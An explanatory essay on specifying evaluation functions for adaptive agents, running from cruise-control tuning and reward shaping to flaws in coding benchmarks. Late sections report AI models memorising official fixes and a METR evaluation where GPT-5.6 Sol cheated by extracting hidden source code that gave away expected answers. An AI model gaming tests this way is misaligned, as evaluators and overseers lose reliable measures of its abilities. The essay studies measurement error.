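# Specifying the evaluation function of an adaptive agent

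## What an evaluation function is and why it must be precise

An evaluation function is the rule an adaptive agent uses to judge how well it is doing from what it measures. For a program that learns chess from its own games, the rule may be the share of games won. For a heating controller that learns the habits of a house, it may be the gap between the set temperature and the room temperature, plus a term for fuel use. Control engineers call this rule an index of performance, biologists call it fitness, and machine-learning researchers call it a reward function.

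An agent is adaptive, roughly, if it changes its own behaviour to do better by its evaluation function. Engineers began serious work on such agents in the 1950s, for aircraft that flew at such a wide range of speeds and heights that no single autopilot setting suited them all. An agent's purpose is whatever its designer or user wants it to bring about, and it may never have been written down. The agent works only from the evaluation function. If a family wants a warm house but the evaluation function counts only the temperature beside the radiator, the controller will adapt until the air there is right, whether or not the rest of the house is warm.

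### Action, response, evaluation, adjustment

Every adaptive agent repeats the same loop. It acts on its surroundings, senses part of their response, computes from that how well it is doing, and adjusts its next action. Engineers call this feedback because the result of one action comes back to shape the next.

In *Adaptive Processes and Control*, Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine learning, and Wally Feurzeig base a general account of agents on this loop. The paper is undated, but its abstract nearly matches that of their *Learning in traffic control* (2002), so it was probably written around 2000. They regard every action of an agent, or of a part of an agent, as an act of control that therefore sits inside an adaptive loop. They build agents out of small loops, which they call elementary adaptive modules. In the 2002 paper they apply this scheme to a model of traffic in which agents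 run the vehicles and control the lights.

One of these modules is the servo, which corrects in proportion to a signed error. It requires the sign and size of the error, and the direction of action that will reduce it. Another is the hill-climber, which Selfridge and Feurzeig call "Run and Twiddle". It tries a change, keeps it if the evaluation improves and reverses it if not. Biologists use the same two words for how bacteria swim. Bacteria run straight while the food gets richer and twiddle to a new heading when it does not. A hill-climber can work without information about where the best setting lies, because it only compares the current evaluation with the previous one, but it wastes trials as a result.

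Selfridge and Feurzeig treat the evaluation function as a parameter of the module that a higher level of the system sets. Selfridge described such a hierarchy of purposes to Husbands in 2006, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*. Drinking coffee has the sub-purposes of finding the cup and moving the arm. A right-handed person with an injured right hand will pick up the cup with the left without thinking about it, so the sub-purposes change while the main purpose stays the same. Selfridge also criticized neural networks and genetic algorithms for relying on a single evaluation function, because he thought an agent needs several at different levels.

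### A car that holds 20 metres per second

A cruise control shows all the parts at a small scale, and *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, uses one for the same reason. Suppose the driver sets the speed to 20 m/s (72 km/h). Every 0.1 s the controller reads the speed v and computes the error, v − 20, which is negative when the car is too slow. It then shifts the throttle away from the position that holds 20 m/s on a level road, by

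correction = −K × (v − 20).

The gain, K, is how strongly the controller reacts to each metre per second of error. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat the correction as the acceleration it produces, in m/s², and ignore engine delay and changes in air resistance.

With K = 0.5, a car doing 18 m/s gets an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration. One reading later it is doing 18.1 m/s, and the error has shrunk from −2 to −1.9. Each reading multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1K, or 0.95, so after five seconds the car is within 0.16 m/s of the target. With K = 2 the multiplier is 0.8, and the error shrinks more than four times as fast. With K = 25 the multiplier is −1.5, so the error grows at every reading, from −2 to +3 to −4.5. In this idealised car, any gain K between 0 and 20 eventually brings the speed to the target.

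A 2 per cent climb slows the car by about 0.2 m/s², and the correction balances this only once the speed has fallen by 0.2/K. The car therefore stays at 19.6 m/s for as long as the climb lasts if K = 0.5, and at 19.9 m/s if K = 2.

The designer cannot know in advance how steep the roads will be or how heavy the load, so the car gets another loop, the tuning loop, which adjusts the gain of the original speed loop. Selfridge told Husbands that the motor cortex works similarly. It changes the gain of a control circuit between the spinal cord and a finger muscle instead of driving the muscle directly.

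Nobody knows the right gain, so the tuning loop has no signed error to correct and must use hill-climbing instead of working as a servo. Suppose it scores each minute of driving by the average squared error, where lower is better. On a long 2 per cent uphill slope, once the speed has settled, a gain of 0.5 scores 0.16. The loop tries 0.6, scores 0.11 and keeps the change. If it had tried 0.4 instead, it would have scored 0.25 and gone back to 0.5. But if the slope eases to 1 per cent just as the loop tries 0.4, the score is about 0.06, and the loop keeps a change that has made the controller worse. Hill-climbing attributes any difference in score to the latest change in gain, even when the road caused it, so a fair comparison depends on how long the loop waits and which roads it averages over.

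### Policy, reward and return

The same car can be described in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from scored trial and error. Selfridge worked in that field too. ML Anthology's *Selfridge, Oliver G* page lists a 1985 robotics paper he wrote with Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two of the founders of reinforcement learning.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In the car, each value of K gives a different policy. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over time, often with less weight on later ones. Training aims for a large return, so the designer puts a minus sign on a quantity that should be small, such as the squared error. At 18 m/s the reward is −4. Starting from that speed on a level road, the return is about −41 with K =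 0.5 and about −11 with K = 2, so K = 2 is the better policy by this measure. The designer specifies only the reward and how to add it up, and the preference for K = 2 follows from these whether or not the designer would have chosen it.

### Adaptive with respect to what

The speed loop can naturally be described as an ordinary controller, and the tuning loop as the part that makes the car adaptive. Gaines, in *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article of the late 1960s, accepts this picture but finds something arbitrary in it. He gives an adaptive controller two levels. The lower level carries out a control policy, and the upper level selects that policy from an allowed set. In what Gaines calls open-loop adaptation, the upper level selects a policy based on an estimate of the conditions, as a car would if it measured the slope and looked up a gain in a table. In closed-loop adaptation,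 it selects a policy based on how well its present and past policies have performed, as the tuning loop does.

A simple servo and a human operator respond differently when somebody reverses the sign of the input. The servo pushes the wrong way and starts to oscillate, and it cannot detect that it is doing harm. A human operator tracking a target reverses his own response in less than half a second.

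But the levels depend on what counts as a policy. If each fixed throttle position is a policy, then the plain speed loop already selects among policies and is itself adaptive. For Gaines, "adaptive" describes a relation between a controller, the system it controls, and the controller's purpose, rather than a property of the controller alone. Since a designer or an observer assigns the purpose, every controller is adaptive from some point of view. He thought much of the early quarrelling over the word came from engineers who had each taken a different classification for granted.

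His remedy is to agree on the classification first. He cuts the controller's dealings with its surroundings into tasks, where a task is any stretch for which one can tell whether the performance was satisfactory. In his worked example a task fixes the properties of the controlled system, its starting condition and a demand signal f(t) that the output x(t) should follow for a time T. The controller passes if

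(1/T) ∫ [f(t) − x(t)]² dt

over that time stays within E², where E is the tolerance. The tester then repeats the task and watches whether failures give way to lasting success.

On the 2 per cent climb with a gain of 0.5, the car runs 0.4 m/s slow. If the tolerance is 0.5 m/s, the car passes from the start. Gaines would call it adapted to the task, though it has shown no adapting, and he notes that a controller which is adapted to all its tasks all the time is "just a very good, but static, controller". If the tolerance is 0.1 m/s, the car fails until the tuning loop has raised the gain to 2 and passes from then on, so anyone can observe it adapting. An owner who cared only about fuel might let the speed drop on hills and regard the rise in gain as a fault. The car and the road are the same in all three cases and only the purpose differs, so a claim that the car adapts cannot be tested until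 somebody has said which purpose is meant.

### Purpose as feedback, and the wrong purpose

Engineers could talk about a machine's purpose in this matter-of-fact way partly because of *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The essay came out of wartime work in which Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that act to reduce the difference between the present state of affairs and a goal.

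Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. If a machine is set to run into a lamp and no signal from the lamp corrects its course, its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even if it hits the lamp. The speed loop meets the requirement. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Taylor called their essay "highly original and provocative" but disagreed with it. Gaines's definition leaves open whether a mechanism can have a purpose of its own, because it treats the purpose as belonging to whoever assigns it.

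Defining purpose as gap-closing does not address whether the goal is the one people meant. Wiener (1960) took up this question seventeen years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He imagined a machine that learns to win a war game under written rules of victory. If the rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may well arrive at a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. He added the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water without specifying how much is enough. The broom does the job it was given, and the apprentice is close to drowning when his master returns.

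Both cases are hypothetical and show what could go wrong rather than how often it does. Still, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, picked out these passages for their overlap with later worries about artificial intelligence. Wiener did not trust supervision to catch the mistake because learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers", as his article's subtitle puts it. If the overseer is too slow to step in, someone has to check the statement of the purpose beforehand.

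### What analysis needs from the statement

Selfridge and Feurzeig also argue, from an engineering perspective, that a purpose must be stated precisely enough to support analysis. A chauffeur can follow the instruction "Drive smoothly at about 20", but it does not determine whether a car that holds a steady 19.4 m/s is doing better or worse than one that keeps switching between 19.6 and 20.4. Average squared error ranks the second car higher, with an error of 0.16 against 0.36. A passenger might disagree with that ranking, but the criterion behind it is now definite enough to dispute. An evaluation function must at least rank the behaviours the agent might choose between.

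However, a ranking may have no best option. Suppose the tuning loop scores only the settled error on the 2 per cent climb. The score is (0.2/K)², which keeps falling as K rises, so for every gain below 20 a slightly larger one does better. At 20 the multiplier is −1 and the speed generally never settles, so there is no best gain. A hill-climber using this score would keep moving towards instability while recording an improvement at each step. In a real car, engine delay would cause instability at a much lower gain. If the score also counts the readings taken while the speed is still settling, a best gain exists, and it is below the gain at which instability begins.

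Selfridge would have objected to talk of a "best". He told Husbands, "We don't optimize, we improve", because "the best" implies a static universe. This describes a hill-climber correctly, since nothing in its procedure refers to an optimum. A faulty score is still a problem, though, because it determines where the improvements lead. The designer can find out where that is by asking which behaviour the score favours in the limit. *Adaptive Control Theory* offers a middle course, a tolerance that classifies performance as satisfactory or not without specifying what would be best.

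The agent must also be able to compute the value from quantities it senses, and soon enough to act on it. It can compute an average over the last minute from 600 readings and a running total. Passenger comfort may be closer to what the driver cares about, but the agent can't compute it from the car's speed, and a complaint at the end of the journey comes too late to use for tuning along the way.

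To predict what adaptation will do, Gaines describes the upper level as a machine whose inputs are tasks. Its present state and the task it receives determine its next state and whether it passes. He calls a controller potentially adaptive to a set of tasks if it would eventually master any one of them through repetition, and compatibly adaptive if it keeps that ability whatever sequence of tasks it has been through. He thinks compatible adaptation is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "adaptation".

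A car's adaptive speed controller may be able to handle either of two tasks at first, but lose the ability to handle one after adapting to the other. Suppose one task is a 2 per cent climb with a tolerance of 0.1 m/s, which needs a gain of at least 2. The other is a level road with a speed sensor that jitters by 0.2 m/s, where the throttle corrections must stay within 0.2 m/s², which needs a gain of at most 1. No single gain meets both requirements, so the tuning loop must be able to raise and lower the gain as the task changes. Suppose also that the designer wants the loop to settle down, and so makes it halve its trial step every minute, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on. Starting from a gain of 0.5, the loop can handle either task. On the climb it raises the gain to 1.5 and then to 2, which is enough. But the remaining steps add up to only 0.5, so the gain can never again fall below 1.5,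 and the car will fail on the level road however long it drives there. If both tolerances are written down, the designer can find this fault with a few lines of arithmetic before anyone builds the car.

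## Choosing what to measure

So far we have assumed that the speed reading is accurate. But a car usually calculates its speed indirectly, by multiplying the rate at which its wheels turn by the circumference of the tyres, and passes the result to the controller. Suppose the owner has fitted tyres 5 per cent smaller than the maker assumed, so that the speedometer reads about 1 m/s high at around this speed. When the controller brings the reading to 20 m/s, the recorded error is zero and the score is perfect, although the car is doing only 19 m/s.

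### From purpose to score

The designer picks a quantity to stand for the driver's purpose, a sensor measures that quantity, and the evaluation function computes the score from the readings. Each step can leave out something the driver cares about.

A driver may want to reach town safely and without a speeding fine. Speed captures part of this but leaves out the distance to the vehicle in front, so a cruise control that measures only speed will score perfectly while it closes on a lorry doing 15 m/s. The speed sensor also adds an error of 1 m/s. Squaring the difference between the measured and target speeds removes its sign, so driving 0.4 m/s too fast is penalised as much as driving 0.4 m/s too slowly, although only driving too fast risks a fine.

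A steady error like the speedometer's is a bias, and it does more lasting harm than random jitter because averaging does not reduce it. If each reading is off by about 0.2 m/s at random, averaging 600 independent readings typically reduces that random error to less than 0.01 m/s, but the 1 m/s bias remains.

Adaptation can make the damage worse. On a 2 per cent descent with a gain of 0.5, the speedometer reading settles at 20.4 m/s and the true speed at 19.4. The tuning loop then raises the gain to 2, which lowers the reading to 20.1 and the true speed to 19.1. The score improves from 0.16 to 0.01, but the squared distance from the 20 m/s the driver wanted grows from 0.36 to 0.81. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody optimises it. Neither loop can detect the fault, because both use the same speedometer. The driver can find it by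 timing a kilometre, which takes 50 seconds at 20 m/s and nearly 53 at 19.

### Settling for an inferior index

Engineers often know of a better measure than the one they use. In *A Survey of the Philosophy and State of the Art of Adaptive Systems*, a Purdue University review for the US Air Force, Cooper, Gibson and colleagues (1960) wrote that an index of performance (I.P.) should indicate how far the system is from its best state and what would bring it closer. They added that many indices are impossible to compute in normal operation without disturbing the system too much, so the engineer "may have to accept an inferior I.P." that is easy to measure in place of an ideal one that cannot be measured.

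Engineers of the 1950s commonly judged a controller by its step response, how it behaves after a sudden change in the target. To measure this in the car, the tuning loop would have to suddenly raise the target speed from 20 to 22 m/s every few minutes with passengers on board. In ordinary driving, it can only use the disturbances that hills cause.

Some qualities are also hard to put into a formula. Most users want a well-damped system, which stops oscillating soon after a disturbance. But Cooper and colleagues knew of no way to write damping explicitly into the index for systems of third order and above (those with at least three interacting stored quantities, such as a car's speed, its throttle position and the response of its engine). Designers often minimised the integral of squared error instead, largely because the mathematics was convenient. The resulting "optimum" settings made such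 systems oscillate too much for most applications. Scoring the time until the error first becomes small had a similar drawback, because a slight oscillation could persist long afterwards.

In each case the designer optimises one quantity, then judges the result by others that the index left out. According to the review, an index should also be selective, meaning that it should change noticeably when the system changes a little. A tuning loop can't make progress if its adjustments barely affect the index. Cooper and colleagues found no analytical method for choosing an index that would guarantee a sensible result, and they left the choice to experience.

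### One bit per game

Other ideal measures are easy to take but come too late. A chess player wants to win, and anyone can check who won, but only once the game is over. In his survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky observed that a machine cannot wait for a remote outcome if it needs the judgement to decide what to try. Practical approximations then have to replace the ideal definition, "usually with some risk of error".

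The result of a game also contains very little information. A win or a loss gives at most one bit, and only when both are equally likely. A beginner who wins one game in a hundred gets about 0.08 bits per game to guide the choice of perhaps 40 moves. Counting draws as a third result raises the maximum to only about 1.6 bits.

The credit-assignment problem, as Minsky called it, is the difficulty of dividing credit for a result among the decisions that led to it. One could give each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but he thought this worked only where the decisions were nearly independent, and machines that decided this way were weak problem-solvers. He quoted Allen Newell, who had worked on chess programs and found it "extremely doubtful" that win, lose or draw gave a machine enough information to learn anything in the time available. Newell was writing about the computers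 of the 1950s. A machine that can play millions of games needs less information from each one, though it still has to divide the credit among its decisions.

Friedberg's program-writing program shows how a poor choice of measure can hinder learning. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for very simple tasks, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. Whenever a program worked, Friedberg's machine reinforced its individual instructions. The machine solved some problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's diagnosis was that an instruction is useful only as part of a group, so credit for a single instruction means little. He also pointed to what he called the mesa phenomenon, in which most small changes make no difference to performance and a few make a very large one, so a hill-climbing program usually can't tell which changes lead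 toward improvement.

Newell's remedy was to break the problem into subgoals and, whenever the machine achieved one, reinforce the rule that had proposed it. Selfridge's coffee drinker has the same structure. In his scheme with Feurzeig, a higher module could set each subgoal as a lower module's evaluation function.

Samuel's checkers program obtained a signal at every move. It scored a position by a weighted sum of features, such as mobility and control of the centre, and compared this with the score it reached by looking several moves ahead. It adjusted the weights according to the sign of the difference. This let it learn many times per game, but from its own estimates. Minsky considered a related design, a machine that learns which events tend to precede reward and then rewards itself when they occur. He warned that unless something stabilises this loop, the machine's values "may drift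 to a non-adaptive condition".

### Rewards for getting closer

Reinforcement-learning researchers call adding rewards for progress "shaping", and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a door and receives a reward of 1 for each step closer and nothing for a step away. Walking straight to the door earns it 10 and ends the task, but stepping forward and back for 100 steps earns it 50. Adding a reward for reaching the door helps only if that reward outweighs what the agent could earn by pacing, which grows with the time allowed.

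In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent circled the starting point at 20 to 50 metres, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

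The paper that Klassen was teaching supplies a cure. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer assign a number Φ, the potential, to every state. Minus the distance to the door would do. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward.

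If γ is 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. Going from A to B earns Φ(B) − Φ(A), and coming back earns Φ(A) − Φ(B), so the round trip earns no extra reward. The same holds for any loop, because each state's potential is added once and subtracted once.

If γ is below 1, the reward at each later step has a smaller weight, and the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on add up to

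[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels against −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the task has an end, the designer makes that term zero by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

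In the door example, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of minus the distance, a step from distance 10 to distance 9 earns 0.9 × (−9) + 10 = 1.9, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−10) + 9 = 0. An agent that paces back and forth forever collects 1.9 on every second step, with weights of 1, 0.81, 0.66 and so on, for a total of 10. An agent that walks straight to the door also collects 10, and so does one that never moves. Their totals therefore differ only by the reward for reaching the door, as the designer intended.

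Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any extra reward not derived from a potential may make a worse policy look best, except one that only rescales all rewards by a positive factor or shifts them by a constant. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that no potential could produce, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies.

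The guarantee covers the best policy, and an agent may stop learning long before it finds that policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several standard learning methods, an agent with a shaping potential makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping but starts with the potential built into its initial estimates of how good each state is. During learning, the potential is in effect a first guess that experience can correct, though a poor guess may slow the agent down. Even a good guess may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind sped up learning only marginally, but was much less sensitive to how large the designer made the extra rewards.

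### Means treated as ends

The problem is worse when the agent is rewarded for being in a useful intermediate state, rather than for the change in potential on the way to it. People who train agents by their own judgements can cause this unintentionally. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces the problem with an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a healthier ice cream would serve her better than more vegetables. The assistant has to distinguish a state's reward, which is what the state is worth in itself, from its value, which includes whatever the state leads to.

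Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to examine how much harm a small confusion of the two can do. In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0 per step, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone, where it gets −1 per step and can either stay or move to the goal. At the goal, it gets a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

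Let M = 100 and ε = 0.001. The best policy is to always try to move on, which takes about 1,002 steps per round and earns 99 per round, or roughly 0.1 per step. The worst is to stay on the stepping stone forever, which earns −1 per step. Suppose the evaluation function credits the stepping stone with 5, a twentieth of the reward at the goal, because it leads there. Always trying to move on then scores 105 per round, still about 0.1 per step, but staying on the stone scores 5 per step, so an agent that optimises this evaluation function will choose the worst policy.

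Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens if the evaluation function mixes in any fixed share of value, even one smaller than a twentieth, once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how such a mixture can arise from a common method of learning a reward function, in which people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour. The method assumes that people judge only by the rewards within each stretch. If they also consider where each stretch leads, and the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε at one in a thousand, this learned reward traps the agent on the stepping stone as soon as M exceeds about 1.001.

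Two features of the world make it vulnerable. The agent can't visit the most rewarding state often, and it can remain as long as it likes in a state that is valuable but unrewarding. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. The agent must climb a ladder to reach a key, and the game ends once it completes the level. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top rung of the ladder indefinitely. Their own theorem on small shares applies only to the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real settings.

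Ng and colleagues' theorem helps to locate the mistake, which is giving the agent the value itself as reward at every step. Value would be harmless as a potential, because the agent would gain nothing by staying on the stepping stone. But using the right form of reward may not be enough if its values are only approximate. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues studied a learned reward based on how an action compares with the best one available, which amounts to the true reward plus a potential-based term. The exact version preserves the best policies, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly in a set of test environments.

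### Software tests as instruments

Developers use software tests to measure how well an AI system can program. They want a working repair, and they measure whether the code passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified was a standard benchmark of this kind for about a year and a half. It has 500 tasks taken from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, but does not see the tests. It passes a task only if the tests for the repair succeed and the tests for everything else still do.

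OpenAI, which had assembled the set in 2024, had reason to expect good readings. Experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. Yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults among the tasks that remained. The audit took the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each. They found material defects in 59.4 per cent of them:

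- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so many valid solutions fail before the tests even run.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.
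- The remaining 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

These percentages refer only to the 138 difficult tasks. They amount to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the whole benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 83.6 per cent, and defective tests would account for most of the gap between the best model and a perfect score. But a model that has memorised the official repair may still pass a defective test.

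An audit of failures can find tests that are too strict, but it is poorly suited to finding undeserved passes. OpenAI found evidence of such passes in its GPT-5.2 model, which had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes. Further probing showed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or official fixes from memory. Strict tests therefore lowered scores on the benchmark, while memorised answers raised them. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

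Leading models' scores on the replacement's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months, and later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A researcher, assisted by AI agents, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

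This time the auditors also looked for tests so thin that incomplete repairs could pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent, their largest disagreement. The published figures imply that undeserved or lucky passes were common. The leading model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers found only 482 without a serious fault, so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so the company has an interest in how people read the scores, but it published worked examples from the first audit that outsiders can check.

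### One set of runs, three scores

The rule that turns measurements into a score can dominate the result, even when everyone agrees on the measurements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a system's ability by its "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

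| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure is consistent with the task's conditions, but it treats a model that could have solved the problem honestly like one that could not. Counting it as success credits the model with solutions it never produced. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. The choice depends on whether evaluators want to learn what the model achieves within the rules or what it could achieve if it followed them. These runs are not enough to determine the second. METR adds that the wording of the prompts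 and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from benchmarks outside METR's own suite. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR said this did not change any of its conclusions.

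## Setpoints, tolerances and quantities to maximise

After choosing what to measure, the designer of an evaluation function must decide which values count as good. The cruise control holds the speed at a setpoint of 20 m/s. Its designer could instead have accepted any speed between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, accepted any speed of at least 19.5 m/s, or chosen to maximise speed.

| Form of target | Score | At 19.6 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
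|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 | −(v − 20)² | −0.16 | 0 | −100 |
| Stay between 19.5 and 20.5 | pass or fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Reach at least 19.5 | pass or fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Go as fast as possible | v | 19.6 | 20 | 30 |

### What the agent knows once it is doing well

At the setpoint the error is zero, so a single reading is enough to establish that the agent cannot do better. If the speed then changes, the error gives the size and direction of the change.

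A band gives less information than a setpoint, but the throttle needs no adjustment while the speed stays inside it. On the 2 per cent climb, the car settles at 19.6 m/s with a gain of 0.5 and at 19.9 m/s with a gain of 2. Both speeds pass, so the tuning loop cannot rank the two gains. If the climb steepens to 3 per cent, the car drops to 19.4 m/s with the lower gain and fails, but holds 19.85 m/s with the higher gain and passes. The scores from the 2 per cent climb do not predict this difference. The designer can restore the direction of the error outside the band by scoring each speed there by its distance from the nearest edge, but all speeds inside the band still score the same.

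A threshold suits quantities that an agent cannot have too much of, such as the fuel left at the end of a journey. It is also the basis of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term from the 1950s for accepting the first option that is good enough. A satisficer can stop searching early and never has to rank the options above the threshold, but its choice depends on the order in which it finds them.

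An agent that maximises a quantity never reaches a score at which it has finished. If the quantity is a car's speed, 30 m/s scores higher than 20, and 40 higher than 30, so the agent keeps accelerating until engine power or a bend in the road limits the car. Holding a setpoint of 20 m/s is formally also maximisation, since the agent maximises −(v − 20)². But the designer knows in advance that the best possible score is 0, and the car reaches it at a moderate speed.

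### A pass mark for a whole task

A tolerance can also apply to a whole stretch of behaviour. In the tasks of *Adaptive Control Theory*, for example, the controller passes if its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) stays within E.

Gaines defines grades of adaptation using only passes and fails, and these grades apply to all controllers, regardless of their internal structure. His example of a potentially adaptive system is a shoe that adapts to the shape of a foot. The shoe may never fit a different foot afterwards, whereas a compatibly adaptive controller keeps its ability to adapt.

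The strongest grade is jointly adaptive. Such a controller is compatibly adaptive, and mastering any one task eventually adapts it to all of them at once. With a tolerance of 0.5 m/s, a car that has mastered the 2 per cent climb can also pass on a 1 per cent climb. Gaines thinks joint adaptation is often trivial, because there is little reason to distinguish tasks that a controller masters together.

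Tasks that no controller can master together are more useful for testing. Gaines reports a proposal to test for learning with two tasks for which joint adaptation is logically impossible. The steep climb and the jittery sensor in the earlier example come close to this, since the climb needs a gain of at least 2 and the sensor a gain of at most 1. If a car with a single adjustable gain repeatedly returns to passing each task, it must be changing the gain.

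However, testing tasks in pairs can mislead. A controller may be jointly adapted to tasks A and B, and also to B and C, yet lose its ability to adapt to A or C when it is given those two in sequence.

A pass or fail is enough for the tester, but the tuning loop also needs the size of the error. On the 2 per cent climb with a tolerance of 0.1 m/s, the car fails at every gain below 2, so pass/fail results in that range do not show that a higher gain is better.

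### Why a servo cannot tune its own gain

A servo needs to know the sign of the error as well as its size. The speed loop can work as a servo because an error of −2 means that the car needs more throttle. The tuning loop cannot, because its score measures only how far the car's overall performance is from zero error, and this distance has no sign.

Suppose the car starts at 18 m/s on a level road and the tuning loop adds up the squared errors. Each reading multiplies the error by m = 1 − 0.1K, so the total is

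4 / (1 − m²).

Gains of 2 and 18 give m values of 0.8 and −0.8 respectively, but the total is 11.1 for both. The best gain is 10, which removes the error in one reading and gives a total of 4. The first gain should therefore go up and the second should come down. Because their totals are the same, the tuning loop has to test a change to determine which direction is right. Going from 2 to 3 lowers the total to 7.8, while going from 18 to 19 raises it to 21.1.

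The designer can avoid these experiments by finding another quantity that does have a sign. At a gain of 2 the successive errors are −2, −1.6 and −1.28, so the car approaches the target from below. At a gain of 18 they are −2, +1.6 and −1.28, so it overshoots at every reading. This idealised car's speed oscillates at any gain above 10, and for longer as the gain approaches 20. A servo could therefore tune the gain by holding the oscillation at some small level, lowering the gain when the oscillation is too strong and raising it when the oscillation is too weak.

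### The MH-96 and its small oscillation

Engineers at Minneapolis-Honeywell used this idea in the MH-96, a flight controller for the X-15. The X-15 was a rocket plane that reached more than six times the speed of sound and a height of 108 km. Over a flight, the dynamic pressure, the pressure due to the aircraft's motion through the air, varied from almost zero to about 90,000 pascals, close to atmospheric pressure at sea level. The same movement of the tail surfaces had almost no effect at the top of the flight and a strong effect lower down, so no fixed gain was ideal throughout.

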